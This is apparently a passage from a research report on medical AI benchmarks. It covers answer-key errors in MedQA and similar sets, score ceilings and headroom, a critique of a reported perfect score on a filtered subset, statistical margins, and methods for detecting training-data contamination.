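When the key is wrong, *r* is close to zero, so nearly the whole mark is lost. When two answers are equally good, *r* is about one half. When a picture is missing, the loss is often smaller still, because the rest of the case may be enough to find the answer.

### What physicians found in MedQA

In *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab, Tu and colleagues, 2024), Google's Med-Gemini team describes a physician review of the whole MedQA test set. At least three US physicians answered each question, judged the recorded answer and noted any missing information. The team then repeatedly drew committees of three raters for each question and counted a fault when all three agreed on it. On average, 3.8% of the questions lacked information, 2.9% had a wrong recorded answer and 0.7% were ambiguous. In total, 7.4% of the 1,273 questions, or about 94, were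 unfit for use.

MedQA's ceiling would be 92.6% if a sound model were marked wrong on every unfit question, and 97.1% if it were marked wrong only on the questions with wrong keys. If it instead matched the key on 60% of the questions with missing information and half of the ambiguous ones, the ceiling would be about 95.2%.

The estimate also depends on how many reviewers must agree to exclude a question. When a majority of a committee was enough, the team discarded up to 20.9% of the test. Med-Gemini scored 91.1% on all the questions, 91.8% after the strict exclusions and 92.9% after the looser ones. Physicians often disagree about whether a question is faulty, so a range describes MedQA's ceiling better than a single number.

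In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) also examined MedQA and concluded that exam-style questions often lack essential clinical context. This criticism covers more than missing images. A question can leave out details a doctor would want and still have an answer that any well-prepared student would choose. Such a question is a weaker test of clinical ability, but it doesn't lower the highest achievable score. In response, the team built MR-Bench from real hospital data, and models score far lower on it than on exams.

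### Questions that every model misses

Having physicians review a whole test is expensive. A cheaper way to find suspect questions is to look for those that every model gets wrong. Nananukul and Kejriwal did this with the twelve main models in their study, leaving out the two they had added.

| Benchmark | All twelve wrong | All twelve right |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 42 of 500 (8.4%) | 286 (57%) |
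| MedMCQA | 48 of 1,000 (4.8%) | 395 (40%) |
| MedBullets | 5 of 303 (1.7%) | 99 (33%) |
| MedQA | 12 of 1,273 (0.9%) | 668 (52%) |
| Total | 107 of 3,076 (3.5%) | 1,448 (47%) |

On 94 of the 107 questions, at least eight models chose the same "wrong" answer. If the models had picked at random among the wrong answers, this would have happened on about 20 questions (about 6% of the four-option questions and 39% of the PubMedQA questions, which have only two wrong answers).

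Some of these questions are clearly damaged. One asks about a figure that the dataset doesn't include, and another has a typo that leaves no well-formed correct option. A third has two options that are cut short, and its key is to check the pulse, but every model chose to assess the patient and call for help. In most of the PubMedQA cases, the difficulty is deciding whether a qualified finding counts as "yes" or "maybe". For example, one title asks whether counting follicles predicts the outcome of fertility treatment better than age and a hormone level do. The key is "maybe", but all twelve models answered "yes".

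Agreement among models doesn't prove that a key is wrong, since models trained on much the same web pages can make the same mistake. Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the answer keys for 612 questions. They mixed the 107 questions with 445 on which the four leading models disagreed and 60 that all twelve had answered correctly. The auditor couldn't see which group a question came from or how the models had answered, and it chose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer then tried to defend each key that the auditor had flagged, and a flag stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key.

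| Audit result | Missed by all twelve (107) | Leading models disagree (445) | Solved by all twelve (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | 18 | 4 | 0 |
| Outdated key | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Another answer equally defensible | 22 | 15 | 0 |
| Ambiguous or flawed question | 24 | 39 | 0 |
| Total flagged | 65 (61%) | 60 (13%) | 0 |

The hidden groups and the second reviewer make this a careful audit, but no clinician checked the results, and Claude may make the same mistakes as the other models. Of the 94 questions on which the models had agreed, 59 remained flagged, and in 45 of these the reviewer's answer matched the models' answer. These matches could reflect errors in the key or mistakes common to all of the models.

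Removing the 125 flagged questions raised every model's score by two to three points. The ranking stayed the same, except that DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had tied with DeepSeek V4 Pro, moved 0.3 points ahead. Faulty keys can therefore make all the models look worse than they are, with little effect on how they compare.

Nananukul and Kejriwal say that the 107 questions limit scores to about 96.5%. The true limit could be higher, because the audit found no fault with 42 of the 107 and a better model might answer those correctly. It could also be lower, because the count misses any question with a wrong key if even one weak model picks the recorded answer by luck. All the models missed only 12 MedQA questions, while the physicians' figure of 2.9% amounts to about 37 wrong keys.

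The audit also didn't sample the 1,076 questions that some models got right and others got wrong, but on which the four leaders agreed. A sample of 60 from the 1,448 questions that every model solved contained no faults, but up to about 5% of those questions, or some 70, could still be faulty.

### Darwin's perfect score

In September 2026, OpenEvidence, which makes a medical search engine and chatbot for clinicians, announced a perfect score on MedQA for its new model, Darwin. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*, the company says that no AI model had done this before. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reports that Darwin answered all 660 questions correctly, but doesn't mention that the test set has 1,273 questions.

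The company's technical post explains that the 660 questions remained after exclusions and a second review. That review covered questions that at least one evaluated model had missed. The remaining questions make up 52% of the test, so 613 were removed. The Med-Gemini team's physicians judged about 94 questions unfit under their strict rule and up to about 266 under the looser one. Removing 613 therefore went far beyond what either rule would justify.

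Even a perfect score on half of a test can't substitute for a score on the whole test, because it depends on which questions are in that half. All twelve of the main models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested answered the same 668 MedQA questions correctly. Anyone who picked 660 of those could report a perfect score for Llama 3.1 8B, which got 67.5% on the full test. There is no evidence that OpenEvidence chose its questions this way.

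OpenEvidence had earlier tested a system on the official USMLE sample exam, using 325 text questions that another research team had already selected. In its post about that result, the company described MedQA as "a set of scraped practice USMLE questions". The official exam is a better source, and because another team chose the questions, the exclusions can't depend on which ones OpenEvidence's own system gets wrong.

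### What 660 out of 660 can support

Suppose that the 660 questions were a fair sample of some larger pool of sound exam questions, and that Darwin's true accuracy on the pool is *p*. The chance of 660 correct answers in a row is *p*⁶⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when

*p* = 0.05^(1/660) ≈ 0.9955.

The result therefore supports a true accuracy of at least about 99.5%, with 95% confidence. Darwin may still make occasional mistakes on such questions, since a model that got one in 500 wrong would have a 27% chance of a perfect score.

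Converting the rivals' percentages, as TechTarget gives them, into numbers of errors shows how small the differences are.

| Model | Score | Errors in 660 | Chance of so one-sided a result between equal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | 100% | 0 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.7% | 2 | 50% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2% | 5 | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% | 6 | 3% |

The last column uses only the questions on which Darwin and the rival differ. Darwin and Claude Fable 5 differ on two, and Darwin is right on both. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to be right on each question, so one of them would be right on both half the time. This result is therefore no evidence that Darwin is better. Only the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which made six errors, passes the usual 5% threshold, and a single result at 3% among three comparisons isn't strong evidence.

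If a physician decided that the answer key was wrong on one of Claude's two missed questions, and that Claude's answer was right, each model would have one error.

Outsiders can't easily repeat the test, because OpenEvidence offers Darwin only as a research preview to institutional partners, research collaborators and academic researchers. TechTarget also quotes the company as cautioning that doctors use such tools to support their judgement, while the benchmark tests the model alone.

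### Why reviewing only missed questions inflates the score

Physicians scrutinize the questions that models get right less closely when they focus on the ones that models get wrong. That focus seems sensible, since many of the answer-key errors are in the questions that models miss.

In a hypothetical test of 700 questions, 14 have wrong keys. A model gets 10 of the sound questions wrong. On the faulty ones, it loses 10 marks for medically correct answers and matches the wrong key 4 times. Reviewers check only the 20 questions where it lost marks. They rightly remove the 10 faulty questions among these, but also remove 3 sound ones because the model's answers seem defensible. That leaves 7 errors on 687 questions, a score of 99.0%.

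A review that removed exactly the 14 faulty questions would leave 686 questions and 10 errors, for a score of 98.5%. The selective review leaves out almost a third of the model's real mistakes and still counts four wrong answers as correct. If the reviewers had found a reason to remove all 10 sound questions that the model missed, it would have scored 100%.

OpenEvidence's second review covered questions that any of the evaluated models had missed, so it could remove the rivals' errors as well as Darwin's. This is fairer than reviewing Darwin's errors alone, but it still pushes every score upwards. It could also affect the ranking if the reviewers knew which model had missed which question. After the review, the final set still contained two of Claude's errors but none of Darwin's.

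Researchers can avoid most of this bias by reviewing every question before running any model, or by adding a random sample of correctly answered questions to the review without telling reviewers which are which. Nananukul and Kejriwal used the second method in their audit, although their sample of 60 such questions was too small to find rare errors. Reporting scores on both the full and cleaned tests, with a list of the removed questions, also helps.

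### When a model agrees with a wrong key

Wrong keys can help detect contamination, because a model that has memorised the benchmark will reproduce errors that a model working from medical knowledge should usually avoid. Suppose physicians find 37 MedQA questions with wrong keys, and models without access to the test choose the keyed answer to these questions about 10% of the time. Such a model would match three or four of the wrong keys. If a model matched 20, that would be very hard to explain without some exposure to the answers.

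For the same reason, a score can be too high to come from correct answers alone. If 2.9% of the keys on the full MedQA test are wrong, a model can't reach 99% without matching most of the wrong keys. We can't conclude that Darwin did this, because the exclusions may have removed those questions. Its answers to the removed questions would be more informative than its 660 correct answers.

Med-Gemini's published scores allow a rough version of the test. Its score rose only from 91.1% to 91.8% when 7.4% of the questions were removed, so it must have agreed with the key on about four in five of the removed questions. About two fifths of those questions had wrong keys, so a model that disagreed with every wrong key could have matched at most about three in five, which means Med-Gemini must have agreed with some of the wrong keys.

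Memorisation is one possible explanation. Another is that some of the keys the physicians rejected were correct. A third is that Med-Gemini had learned the question writers' habits, because Google had trained it on MedQA's training split, which comes from the same study sites and probably contains similar errors. Training labels can greatly affect scores. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports that updating the training labels changed measured test accuracy by almost 9 points on another clinical benchmark, whose reference answers were partly generated by a language model.

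A model's agreement with an outdated answer key is poor evidence of memorisation, because the model can learn the old advice from old textbooks without ever seeing the question. The same is true when the key repeats a popular misconception. The best evidence is agreement with a clerical mistake, such as a key that names the wrong letter, since no medical text would lead a model to that answer.

In Nananukul and Kejriwal's audit, 18 of the 22 keys judged wrong belonged to questions that all twelve models had missed, so no model had given the wrong keyed answer to those questions. This is weak evidence against memorisation, because the audit concentrated on questions that the models had missed or disagreed about. If all the models had memorised a wrong key, the question would be among the 1,448 that every model "solved", and the auditor saw only 60 of those.

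## How much headroom is left for the strongest models?

The strongest models have very little headroom left on MedQA. The best score on the full test is 96.9%, and the Med-Gemini team's physician review implies a ceiling between about 93% and 97%. MedMCQA and HealthBench Professional still leave room for a better model to outscore the current best. The headroom on PubMedQA depends almost entirely on which ceiling one accepts.

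### The newest scores

| Benchmark | High score | Model | Date | Questions and scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 96.9% | GPT-6.1 Sol, low reasoning effort | October 2026 | All 1,273, four options |
| MedMCQA | 83.8% | Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna | September 2026 | 1,000 development questions |
| PubMedQA | 81.6% | Qwen 3.7 Plus | September 2026 | 500, with abstracts |
| MedBullets | 89.1% | GPT-5.6 Luna | September 2026 | 303, four options |
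| HealthBench Professional | 63.4% | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 525 conversations, length-adjusted |
| HealthBench | 67.2% | GPT-5 | 2025 | 5,000 conversations, GPT-4.1 as judge |

The MedQA score comes from Freyer and colleagues, and the next three rows come from Nananukul and Kejriwal's results, published in November. The HealthBench Professional score comes from a blog post by the software company Vellum on OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra. The HealthBench score is OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5, and later models have probably passed it. MedXpertQA and LongHealth are missing because recent scores for the strongest models are hard to find.

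Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna tied for the best MedQA score in Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests, at 94.7%. Two weeks later, Freyer and colleagues tested newer models, six of which scored above 95%. Gemini 3.8 Flash came second with 96.8%. Neither team tested flagship models such as GPT-6 Astra, so the true best score may be higher. OpenEvidence's score of 100% for Darwin, reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026), doesn't belong in the table because it covers only 660 of the questions.

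Scores from different teams are hard to combine, even when the questions are identical. Llama 4 Maverick scored 89.9% on MedQA when Nananukul and Kejriwal tested it and 83.8% when Freyer and colleagues did, probably because Freyer's team asked for only a letter, which leaves a model without built-in reasoning no space to work through the case. Technical failures also affect scores. GLM-5 scored 89.7% when failed requests counted as wrong answers and 95.0% after the team repeated them.

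### HealthBench Professional since April

When OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026, the leading models had similar scores, but the benchmark was far from saturated. Wizwand's leaderboard page, *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)*, lists the scores from OpenAI's paper: 48.1% for GPT-5.4, 47.0% for Claude Opus 4.7, 46.2% for GPT-5, 45.9% for GPT-5.2 and 43.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 60.5%, according to the model directory LLM Reference, and in September Astra scored 63.4%.

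The ranking of the top models is less certain than the rise in scores. In OpenAI's comparison, as Vellum reports it, Astra leads Claude Fable 5 (60.9%), GPT-5.6 Sol (60.5%) and Claude Fable 5.1 (56.6%). But the leaderboard site LLM Stats lists Claude Fable 5 at 66.0%, which would put it ahead of Astra. Fable 5's two scores differ by 5.1 points, twice Astra's lead over it. The difference is probably due to scoring, since LLM Reference warns that OpenAI's scores are not comparable with those in Anthropic's system cards, the safety and performance reports published with new models.

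Astra's figure may also be out of date. OpenAI revised the model's HealthBench values on 22 September because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations, according to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Vellum's 63.4% comes from the launch announcement, which came out almost three weeks before that correction.

### Relative headroom

Four points of headroom mean more on a test where guessing earns 55% than on one where it earns 10%. *Relative headroom* allows for this by dividing the headroom by the whole distance between guessing and the ceiling:

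relative headroom = (ceiling − best score) / (ceiling − chance score).

It is 100% when the best model does no better than guessing, and 0% when it reaches the ceiling.

The calculation needs a ceiling, which falls below 100% because some items are faulty. A generous choice is to count as unanswerable only the items that all twelve of Nananukul and Kejriwal's main models missed. On MedQA there were 12 of these, which puts the ceiling at 99.1%. The relative headroom is then

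(99.1 − 94.7) / (99.1 − 25) = 4.4 / 74.1 ≈ 6%.

The table uses the best scores from the same study throughout.

| Benchmark | Generous ceiling | Best score | Chance score | Relative headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 99.1% | 94.7% | 25% | 6% |
| MedBullets | 98.3% | 89.1% | 25% | 13% |
| MedMCQA | 95.2% | 83.8% | 25% | 16% |
| PubMedQA | 91.6% | 81.6% | 33% | 17% |

With GPT-6.1 Sol's 96.9%, MedQA's relative headroom falls to 3%.

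The strongest models may have almost no headroom left on MedQA. Sol missed 40 of the 1,273 questions. The Med-Gemini team's physicians rejected the recorded answer to about 37 of the 1,273, so a model that gave only sound answers would get about 1,236 right, three more than Sol. Even if that model beat Sol on three questions and lost to it on none, the result wouldn't show that it was better. When two equally good models differ on three questions, one of them gets all three right and the other none a quarter of the time. If the physicians were right about the keys, MedQA can no longer show that any model with sound medical knowledge is better than Sol, and a model could get a clearly higher score only by matching wrong keys.

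Under the generous ceiling, a better model could answer 28 more questions correctly, easily enough for a clear result. The real number is probably closer to three than to 28, because the generous count leaves out most of the wrong answer keys that the physicians found. Sol also scores above the 95.2% ceiling, which treats some questions with missing information as unanswerable. Either those questions are more answerable than the physicians thought, or models have become good at guessing what the examiner had in mind.

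MedMCQA has more headroom. The two leaders missed 162 of 1,000 questions, and only 48 of them were missed by all twelve models. Nananukul and Kejriwal also list a human expert score of 90% from earlier work. If that were the ceiling, MedMCQA's relative headroom would still be about 10%.

For HealthBench Professional, the chance score can be set to zero, since a random reply would meet almost none of the positive criteria. The ceiling is unknown. If a perfect reply could earn every point, Astra's launch score would leave 37% of the scale as headroom. If conflicting or debatable criteria limited sound replies to 80%, the headroom would be 21% of the range up to that limit. Both figures are higher than for any of the exam sets in the table.

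### Where PubMedQA's headroom goes

PubMedQA has the largest relative headroom of the four, but this depends heavily on assumptions such as the chance score. If the chance score is set to the 55.2% earned by always answering "yes", relative headroom rises from 17% to 27%.

The ceiling matters more. Many papers compare models with the human score of 78.0%. With that as the ceiling, the result is

(78.0 − 81.6) / (78.0 − 33.3) ≈ −8%,

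so the headroom has gone, and Qwen 3.7 Plus is already above the top of the scale. But 78.0% is only a lower bound on human performance. Using the 90.4% of the annotator who could read the conclusion would leave 15%, close to the generous estimate. That ceiling is probably too high for a model, though, because the conclusion often settles whether a finding counts as "yes" or "maybe", and models don't see it.

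PubMedQA scores suggest that the benchmark's practical ceiling is low. GPT-4 reached 81.2% in 2023, and the best score three years later is 0.4 points higher. Over the same period, the best MedMCQA score in Nananukul and Kejriwal's table rose by about 10 points. They remark that PubMedQA has almost no headroom beyond the 2023 result, yet conclude that only MedQA is saturated. These claims are hard to reconcile unless "saturated" means only that models have clearly passed human experts.

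Weak models also do surprisingly well on PubMedQA. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of the fourteen models overall, scored 77.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is about 200 times as large and beat it by 27 points on MedQA, scored 76.0%. Because the weaker model scored higher, better medical models probably won't raise the top score much. The remaining gap between 82% and 92% seems to consist mainly of judgement calls on which a sensible reader could disagree with the annotators.

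### Which rankings are real?

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that someone could have asked, so every score has a sampling error. For a score *p* on *n* items that are each right or wrong, the 95% margin is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

| Benchmark | Items | Score | Margin either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 94.7% | 1.2 points |
| MedMCQA sample | 1,000 | 83.8% | 2.3 points |
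| PubMedQA | 500 | 81.6% | 3.4 points |
| LongHealth | 400 | 87% | 3.3 points |
| MedBullets | 303 | 89.1% | 3.5 points |

The LongHealth score here is an average for large open models. Its margin of error is too small because the formula assumes that the questions are independent, but LongHealth's 400 questions concern only 20 patients. A model that misreads one patient's file may get several questions wrong at once, so the test provides less information than 400 independent questions would.

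The calculation differs for HealthBench Professional because each reply earns a share of the points. The margin is 1.96 times the standard deviation of the replies' scores, divided by √525. If the standard deviation is 30 points, which is a guess, the margin is 2.6 points. If every reply scored either 0 or 100%, the margin would be 4.1 points. Astra's leads of 2.5 points over Claude Fable 5 and 2.9 over GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore too small to trust without the scores for each conversation. Its 6.8-point lead over Fable 5.1 is large enough under either assumption.

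The top four models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study were GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen 3.7 Plus and the two versions of DeepSeek V4. Their intervals overlap on all four benchmarks, so the study can identify a leading group but can't rank the models within it. On PubMedQA, the intervals of all fourteen models overlap the leader's.

The tie on MedMCQA would be the easiest to break. Running all 4,183 development questions instead of the sample of 1,000 would cut the margin of error from 2.3 points to 1.1.

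Two models can differ in accuracy even when their intervals overlap. A better test, as with Darwin and its rivals, uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On MedQA, GPT-6.1 Sol missed 40 questions and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash missed 57, and their intervals overlap. But if they missed at least 16 or so of the same questions, the test would favour Sol at the usual 5% threshold. That many shared misses is plausible, since good models tend to miss the same questions when the answer key is wrong. Freyer and colleagues published the results for each question, so anyone can check. No test will separate Sol from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which missed 41.

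The same study shows that a one-point gap on MedQA means little. The team tested three models at two levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering. More effort raised GPT-6 Luna's score by 1.0 point and Qwen3.8-27B's by 1.3, but lowered DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's by 0.9. None of these changes was statistically significant at the 5% level after correction for the number of comparisons.

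### What the Medmarks averages show

Medmarks (Warner et al., May 2026) is the broadest comparison of models' medical scores under one set of procedures. It covers 61 models in 71 configurations, since some models were tested at more than one setting. A program can check the answers on 19 of its 30 benchmarks, and judge models grade the other 11. The overall ranking is by weighted win rate, which measures how a model does against the others across the benchmarks, not its average accuracy.

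Models rank quite differently on the checkable benchmarks than on the judged ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the checkable benchmarks but eighth of twelve on the judged ones. GPT-5.2 came fifth on the checkable benchmarks and first on the judged ones.

Warner and colleagues also rank the benchmarks by difficulty, using the average score of all the models. MedXpertQA is the hardest checkable benchmark, at 0.24. LongHealth is among the easiest, with 0.83 and 0.80 on its first two tasks. Headroom depends on the best score, so it can't be calculated by subtracting these averages from 1, since they include models small enough to run on a phone.

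A benchmark's Medmarks average can overstate the headroom left for the strongest models. MedQA's average is 0.78, which is 22 points below a perfect score, but the best model now scores 96.9%, leaving only 3.1 points. MedMCQA's average is 0.66, 18 points below its best recent score.

On LongHealth, the smallest models averaged between 0.57 and 0.70, and the large open models averaged 0.87. Proprietary models from the leading companies, a separate group, did better than the large open models across the checkable benchmarks as a whole, so the best LongHealth scores are probably well above 0.87. With 400 questions, the test has little power to rank models that score that high.

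On MedXpertQA, the large open models averaged about 0.29 and the smallest about 0.15. Each question has ten options, so guessing would score 0.10. The smallest models had covered 6% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score, and the large ones 21%. Warner and colleagues take the narrow gap in raw scores as a sign that the questions are beyond current models of every size, but the adjusted figures show that size helped a great deal. Stronger models should be expected to do better still. The suite's newest models date from before the summer of 2026, so its results don't show how much headroom is left on MedXpertQA. It is very likely more than on MedQA, but at most 76 points.

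### What does a saturated score still tell?

A benchmark that can't rank the best models may still predict how well models in general will do at clinical work. In *Questioning Our Questions*, Kim and Yoon (2025) collected 168 studies that had each tested at least three language models in a clinical setting, with 702 evaluations of 85 models in total. For each clinical task, they compared the models' ranking with their ranking on a benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

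MedQA had the highest correlation with clinical results, at 0.59, and PubMedQA had one of the lowest, at 0.39. MedMCQA's correlation was 0.54, the same as that of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Much of the correlation between medical exam scores and clinical results may therefore reflect general ability.

MedQA predicted some clinical tasks far better than others.

| Clinical task | Correlation with MedQA | Number of tasks |
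|---|---|---|
| Choosing treatment | 0.80 | 5 |
| Clinical knowledge | 0.70 | 25 |
| Diagnosis | 0.70 | 26 |
| Answering patients | 0.52 | 7 |
| Overall management | 0.48 | 14 |
| Extracting information from text | 0.28 | 13 |

This fits MedQA's questions, which ask for diagnoses and treatments and never require a model to explain anything to a patient or find a detail in a long file. But the "clinical" evaluations are often exams themselves. Two thirds used multiple-choice questions, and 39% drew on board exams or quizzes. MedQA scores had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on tasks taken from board exams and 0.54 with scores on tasks built from case descriptions, so the overall correlation partly reflects how well scores on one exam predict scores on another.

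The estimates are also rough. A typical task compared only three or four models, and with three models and no ties the correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. About 42% of the medical benchmark scores were missing, and the researchers filled them in statistically. The clinical results are noisy too. When Kim and Yoon combined them into one estimate per model, Anthropic's early Claude 1.1 scored higher than the much newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, most likely because different studies had tested them. Such noise weakens correlations, so the true correlation between MedQA scores and clinical ability may be higher than 0.59.

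The study is less reassuring about the strongest models of 2026. It covers papers up to January 2025 and models from small versions of Llama 1 to GPT-4o, which differ widely in ability. A benchmark can rank such a varied group fairly well without showing which of two models is better when their scores differ by only a point, just as height predicts success at basketball among all adults but much less among professionals. Kim and Yoon note that the study leaves out newer reasoning models.

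MedQA remains informative where scores are still spread out, as they are among the small models a hospital can run on its own computers. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that Qwen 3.5 9B scored 91.9% and Llama 3.1 8B, which is almost the same size, scored 67.5%. The 24-point gap is about ten times the larger of the two sampling margins, so a hospital choosing between them has good reason to prefer Qwen for questions about diagnosis and treatment. The hospital would need a different test to compare them on extracting facts from patients' records, where MedQA's correlation with clinical results was only 0.28.

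## How can one tell whether a model has seen the questions?

A hospital that chooses Qwen 3.5 9B for its MedQA score would want to know whether the model was trained on the test questions. Which methods a tester can use to check depends on how much of the model they can access.

| Access | Methods | Who can use them |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Search for overlapping text | Usually only the developer |
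| Token probabilities | Membership tests, order test | Anyone, if the model is open |
| Text output | Completion, hidden option, paraphrase quiz, reconstruction | Anyone |

All methods for detecting contamination rest on assumptions, and a method fails when its assumptions are false. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024), a survey of the field, therefore groups the methods by their assumptions.

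### Searching the training data

The most direct method is to look for the benchmark's text in the training data. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* describes how Google did this for Med-PaLM 2. A question counted as overlapping if any training document contained all of it, or at least 512 consecutive characters of it. The team left the answer options out of the search because websites format and order them differently, which would have caused some copies to be missed.

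The invented question about the transplant patient has just under 500 characters, so the search would count it as a match only if a document contained all of them. It would miss a translation, or a copy on a study site that had changed "kidney transplant" to "renal transplant". Short questions cause false matches instead, because a phrase such as "Allopurinol acts by inhibiting" probably appears in many pharmacology texts written by people who never saw the exam. The search also counts documents that contain a question but not its answer.

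A real match doesn't show that the model gained from it. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) reports a search for 302 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It found 512-character matches for 51 of them, none published in 2022 or 2023. The model diagnosed the older and newer cases about equally well, but this is weak evidence that the overlap mattered little, because only about a fifth of the older cases had a match. If the overlap had raised accuracy on those cases by 20 points, the average for all the older cases would have risen by only about 4 points, which is hard to detect with 65 newer cases for comparison.

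Teams that build on another company's model may be unable to check all of its training data for test questions. *MedPsy* (Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues, 2026) flagged 0.24% of MedQA (about three questions), 0.02% of MedMCQA and 11.48% of the health questions in MMLU as contaminated. The true rates could be higher, because the paper's small medical models start from Alibaba's Qwen3, whose training data are not public.

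### Reading the token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. With an open model, a tester can feed in a benchmark question and see how probable the model found each token. The average log-probability of a text *x* with *n* tokens is

*ℓ*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁).

Training a model on a text raises the probability the model assigns to it, so a *membership test* treats an unusually high probability as a sign that the text was in the training data. Some versions use only the least probable tokens, because an unseen text usually contains a few very improbable words. Stock phrases such as "Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?" produce false positives because they are predictable even if the model has not seen the question. False negatives are also common, because a text that appeared once among trillions of tokens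 may have almost no effect on the probability.

LLM Dataset Inference combines weak evidence from many questions. It needs a second set of questions, similar in every respect, that the model has certainly not seen. Using half of each set, the tester computes dozens of scores that estimate whether the model was trained on a question, and fits a formula that uses them to separate the two sets. The tester then applies the formula to the other halves and checks whether the suspected questions look significantly more like training data. If the sets also differ in style or difficulty, that difference can produce a false positive.

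Unseen questions of the same kind are hard to find, so Post-Hoc Dataset Inference uses imitations of the suspected text written by a small model. CoDeC needs no second set. It measures the probability the model assigns to a question, first alone and then with another question from the same benchmark placed before it. The added question usually raises the probability if the benchmark is unfamiliar, because it reveals the format and vocabulary. If the model has memorised the benchmark, the added question may lower it. The CoDeC score is the share of questions that become less probable, and a score above 80% counts as strong evidence of contamination.

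The order test, described in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023), relies on the fact that the order of a benchmark's questions is often arbitrary. A model that has never seen the file should assign the published order no higher a probability than a shuffled one. If the tester compares the published order with 999 random ones, the published order has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most probable by luck. The paper reports that the test works on sets of 1,000 questions and on models with as few as 1.4 billion parameters, even when the data appeared only a few times in training. It found little evidence of widespread contamination in four public models. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) later applied the test to models of about 7 billion parameters and got positive results for several multilingual benchmarks, none of them medical.

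The test can give a false positive if the published order isn't arbitrary, for example when questions on the same topic are grouped together. MedQA should be fairly safe from this, because Jin and colleagues divided its questions at random. But the test would miss contamination if a model had learned MedQA's questions from the study sites they came from, where they appear in a different order.

### How reliable are the probability-based detectors?

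*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, June 2026) tested three methods for detecting contamination, LLM Dataset Inference, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference and CoDeC, on 25 models. Only 201 of the 335 verdicts (60%) were correct.

Under ideal conditions, with suitable unseen text for comparison, LLM Dataset Inference was right in 28 of 32 tests on Pythia, a family of models with public training data. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference was right in 12 and CoDeC in 16.

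The detectors did much worse on medical benchmarks. Zarzecki and colleagues tested seven medical models, including two versions of MedGemma, on the training and test splits of MedQA and MedMCQA. They counted the training splits as seen and the test splits as unseen, which gave 28 cases for each detector. LLM Dataset Inference classified 18 correctly and CoDeC 11. Always answering "not seen" would have been correct in 14.

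LLM Dataset Inference correctly identified all 14 test splits as unseen but only four of the 14 training splits as seen. It missed MedQA's training split for every model, with p-values from 0.17 to 0.99 against a threshold of 0.1. All four successes were on MedMCQA, and they may partly reflect differences between the questions themselves, because MedMCQA's training questions come from mock tests and its other splits from real exams. MedQA is a fairer test because its questions were split randomly.

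The same weakness probably explains some clear false alarms. The training records of OLMo 2, an open model, show that it didn't train on the training splits of MMLU or of DROP, a reading test. LLM Dataset Inference reported that all three sizes of the model had trained on both training splits.

The other two detectors failed for different reasons. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference had only 2,000 texts to learn from, and its imitations were so poor that a simple classifier could tell them from real text without using the suspected model. When it had far more text than a typical benchmark contains, its correct verdicts rose from 12 to 23 out of 32. CoDeC could distinguish broad types of source but gave nearly the same score to the training and test splits of one dataset. It gave both MedGemma models a score of zero on MedQA's training split.

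Zarzecki and colleagues ran the detectors mostly with default settings, so careful tuning might improve the results. They conclude that these tests can't replace a record of what went into the training data.

### Asking the model to finish a question

Companies often don't release token probabilities, so outsiders have to work with the text a model writes. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (March 2023), Nori, King and colleagues gave GPT-4 the first half of exam questions and asked it to continue. They then compared its output with the real second half, character by character, and counted a match as near-exact if fewer than 5% of the characters differed.

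None of GPT-4's continuations of the official USMLE materials reached 50% overlap. On SQuAD 2.0, a widely copied reading test, it reproduced questions with 99% overlap 17% of the time, which shows that the method can detect memorisation in GPT-4. The difference suggests that the official USMLE questions were less common in the training data than SQuAD's, but GPT-4 may still have seen them a few times.

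Nori and colleagues describe the method as having high precision but unknown recall, so a match is good evidence of exposure, but the absence of one proves little. They also thought exposure unlikely because the official materials were behind a paywall. The 2,173 self-assessment questions they bought were paywalled, but the sample exam was free to download. Their null result is also not evidence about MedQA, whose questions came from study sites. In a second paper that year, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), the group acknowledged that such tests can't guarantee that a model hasn't seen the data.

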